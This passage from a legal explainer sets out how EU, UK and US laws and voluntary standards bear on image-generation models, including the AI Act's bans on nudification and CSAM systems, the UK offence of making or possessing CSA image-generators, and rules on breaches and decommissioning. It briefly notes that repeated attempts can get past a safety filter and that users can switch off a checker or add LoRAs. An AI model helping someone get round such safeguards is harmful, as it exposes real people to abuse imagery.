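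The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to protect those models and the machines that hold them, and to report serious incidents. Models are presumed to pose this risk if their training took more than 10^25 calculations.

A typical image model probably falls below this threshold. Take the 268,000 hours on B200 chips that Anlatan reports for NovelAI's latest model. Each chip can do at most about 2.25 × 10^15 calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total is at most

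268,000 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

or about a fifth of the threshold. The real figure is probably lower, since chips rarely run at full speed throughout training. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. When image generation is part of a large language model, the training of the whole model counts, so the largest of these systems probably exceed the threshold.

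Below that threshold, the developer of a general-purpose model mainly has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from much of the documentation. None of these duties would have required Anlatan to protect its weights better.

Developers above the threshold can follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Those who sign its security chapter agree to protect a model's weights until they delete them securely or publish them. Shutting down a hosted model therefore doesn't end the commitment.

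The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, will do more for home users. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell such products must fix security flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The law would cover a commercial image program that people install, but it largely exempts free software that nobody sells, which probably includes many ComfyUI plug-ins. It's less clear whether a weights file counts as a product on its own.

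### The ban on non-consensual sexual images and CSAM

Two new bans in the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The bans prohibit providers from offering systems intended to make such pictures, such as "nudification" apps. They also apply to providers of general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the pictures and correct observed or reported misuse.

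The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, list possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

The regulation doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, about 0.5% of the sexual prompts produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one such picture, so it is important to detect repeated attempts as well as block single prompts. Stable Diffusion's own checker missed most harmful attempts in one test, so it would be much harder to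 defend as adequate.

Home users can also switch that checker off. The European Union expects providers to consider foreseeable ways of getting round a safeguard without significant technical modification. Changing a setting probably doesn't count as significant, while retraining the model probably does. Adding a LoRA that somebody else has trained falls in between, because it takes the user little effort but changes what the model can draw.

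A company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it does so to make the forbidden material, not if the system produces it by accident. Alexandersson (2026) writes in the Swedish blog post *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the ban on use also applies to private individuals. This is probably too broad, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. People who make the forbidden material privately may still be committing a crime under national law.

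National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). When the bans took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but no model hubs, what they were doing about nudification apps.

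The Act applies to providers outside the EU if they offer their systems there. Still, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That report came too soon after the ban to judge enforcement.

### Does a provider have to act on an older model?

EU rules treat older systems differently depending on the duty. A high-risk system already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system. Providers therefore have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve security.

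The EU AI Act's rule on marking AI-generated content applies to older systems. Providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider that hosts an old image model without a watermark therefore has to add a mark or stop offering the model in the EU. Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for such models, including documentation.

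The new bans have no grace period, and the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't override them. A provider who still runs an old image service should assume that the service needs adequate safeguards now. The provider might argue that the ban covers only "placing on the market", which the Act defines as making a system available for the first time, and that this happened years ago. That argument looks weak for a hosted service, because the provider still controls the system and is expected by law to correct reported misuse.

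A developer who published weights in 2022 and no longer distributes them has a stronger defence, because they may have done nothing since the ban began. The European Union accepts in the recitals that corrective measures must be reasonable for the way a system was released, and gives open-source releases as an example. Publishing a corrected checkpoint and warning users might be reasonable, but recalling every copy would be impossible.

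It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights, because it applies to AI systems, and a system normally includes software and a way to use the model. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to its bans, but Alexandersson notes that someone who distributes only the weights may not be in the same position as someone who offers a finished tool. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Its earlier *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

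Responsibility therefore depends on what each person does with the old model:

- A company that hosts the model is responsible for the service it offers, even if another developer made the weights.
- A business that builds an app on a hosted model can become a provider itself if it sells the app under its own name.
- Someone who trains a LoRA rarely takes on the original developer's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally reserve these for changes that use more than a third of the original training computation. But someone who sells a finished tool for undressing people comes under the ban.
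- A model hub must act on reports of illegal files under the EU's Digital Services Act. It can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such a file and leaves it online.

### Models made for child abuse images in the UK

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, will make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or help create them. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover a checkpoint, a LoRA or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

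The offence includes possession, so it can apply to copies that nobody can recall. Someone who downloaded an abusive LoRA before a hub removed it could commit the offence by keeping it. A general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably outside the definition because its developers didn't make it to produce abuse images, even though its training data included some.

A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was. Another defence protects people who received the file without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting service doesn't commit the offence if it was unaware of the file when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly on finding out. Company directors and managers can also be guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent.

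These sections were not in force when the Act became law, and the government's legislation website still marked them as prospective in late August 2026. The same is true of the provisions for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

The Act also lets the Secretary of State authorise organisations to possess such generators for approved purposes, such as testing what a model can do. The offence already has a defence for preventing or investigating crime, but a child-safety group would have to prove it in court. With authorisation, the group would know before it started that its work was lawful. In the EU, the ban on CSAM systems doesn't apply where national law recognises a right to carry out the work, and the recitals give safety testing as one example.

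Other parts of the Act deal with sexual images of adults. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) describes a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours and personal criminal liability for failing to comply. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists an offence of creating or distributing nudification tools.

### Pictures and large models in the US

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty.

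The law applies to published pictures and doesn't require anyone to change or withdraw the model that made them. A hub that displays users' sample pictures would probably have to remove an unlawful one, but the LoRA used to make it could stay online under this law.

No general federal law appears to cover protecting image models' weights or retiring models. The FTC can act against companies with unfair or deceptive security practices, but this power isn't specific to AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. This training threshold is ten times the EU's and about 45 times the estimated figure for NovelAI's latest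 model, so the law excludes most companies that make only image models.

### Intruders, breaches and uploaded photographs

Breaking into an image-generation system is a crime under laws that predate such systems, including the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. EU countries have similar offences. These laws cover using stolen keys and hijacking ComfyUI servers, and Microsoft relied partly on US computer-fraud law against Storm-2139. They apply less clearly to distillation, because someone who copies a model through a valid account may only have broken the provider's terms.

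Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a service must tell the data-protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. UK law has the same rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches.

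A leak of prompts linked to email addresses would normally trigger these duties. The theft of a weights file often wouldn't, because the file may contain no personal data. A stolen API key wouldn't either if the thief used it only to make new pictures and saw none of the customer's records. This is another reason the public hears about few of these incidents.

The GDPR also protects the person in an uploaded photograph. If a user uploads a classmate's picture, the service must protect it, keep it no longer than necessary and have a legal basis for processing it. If the picture leaks and finding the classmate would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR allows a public announcement instead of direct notice, though the classmate may never see it.

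Every US state has its own breach-notification law, which generally lists the types of information it covers, such as a name together with a Social Security number. A leak of intimate prompts or pictures may therefore require notice in one state but not in another.

### Voluntary standards on updating and decommissioning

Standards give companies more direct advice about old models than the law does. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends having procedures to decommission AI systems safely and making specific people responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI adds that a company should consider how long to keep data, whether data could leak after shutdown and which other systems depend on the model.

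The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US agency CISA and partners in other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023. The guidelines recommend automatic updates by default, but also advise treating a major change to the data, model or prompts as a new version and testing it again. Providers can help customers adapt to changes by offering previews and versioned APIs. A provider that switches an alias to a new model without warning follows the advice on automatic updates but leaves customers no time to test.

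The British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, asks developers and operators to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when they decommission a model. It also asks developers to provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Another ISO standard, ISO/IEC 5338, includes disposal among the stages of an AI system's life. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't prove that its model weights are safe from theft.

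All these standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. A hospital's contract, for example, could require a supplier to follow one. The standards also give little practical help once outsiders have downloaded a checkpoint.

### Duties and their status in early December 2026

| Duty | Who bears it | Hosted or open-weight | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems (EU) | Provider of the system | Both, but rarely image generators | No, starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
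| Protecting models with systemic risk (EU) | Developer of the model | Both, but probably few image-only models | Yes, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| No systems for non-consensual sexual images or CSAM (EU) | Providers and professional users | Both, but unclear for weights alone | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated pictures (EU) | Provider of the system | Both | Yes, including for older systems since 2 December 2026 |
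| Security updates for software (EU) | Companies that sell it | Mainly programs that users install | Partly, with most duties from 11 December 2027 |
| No making, possessing or supplying CSAM generators (UK) | Anyone, including home users | Both | Enacted, but not in force in late August 2026 |
| Removing intimate images within 48 hours (US) | Platforms that host users' content | Applies to pictures, not models | Yes, since 19 May 2026 |
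| Publishing how unreleased weights are protected (California) | Largest AI developers | Mainly hosted | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Protecting personal data and reporting breaches (EU and UK) | Service that controls the data | Mainly hosted | Yes |
| No breaking into computers or accounts | Everyone | Both | Yes |
| Planning updates and decommissioning (NIST, NCSC and ISO) | Organisations that choose to follow the standards | Mainly hosted | Voluntary |
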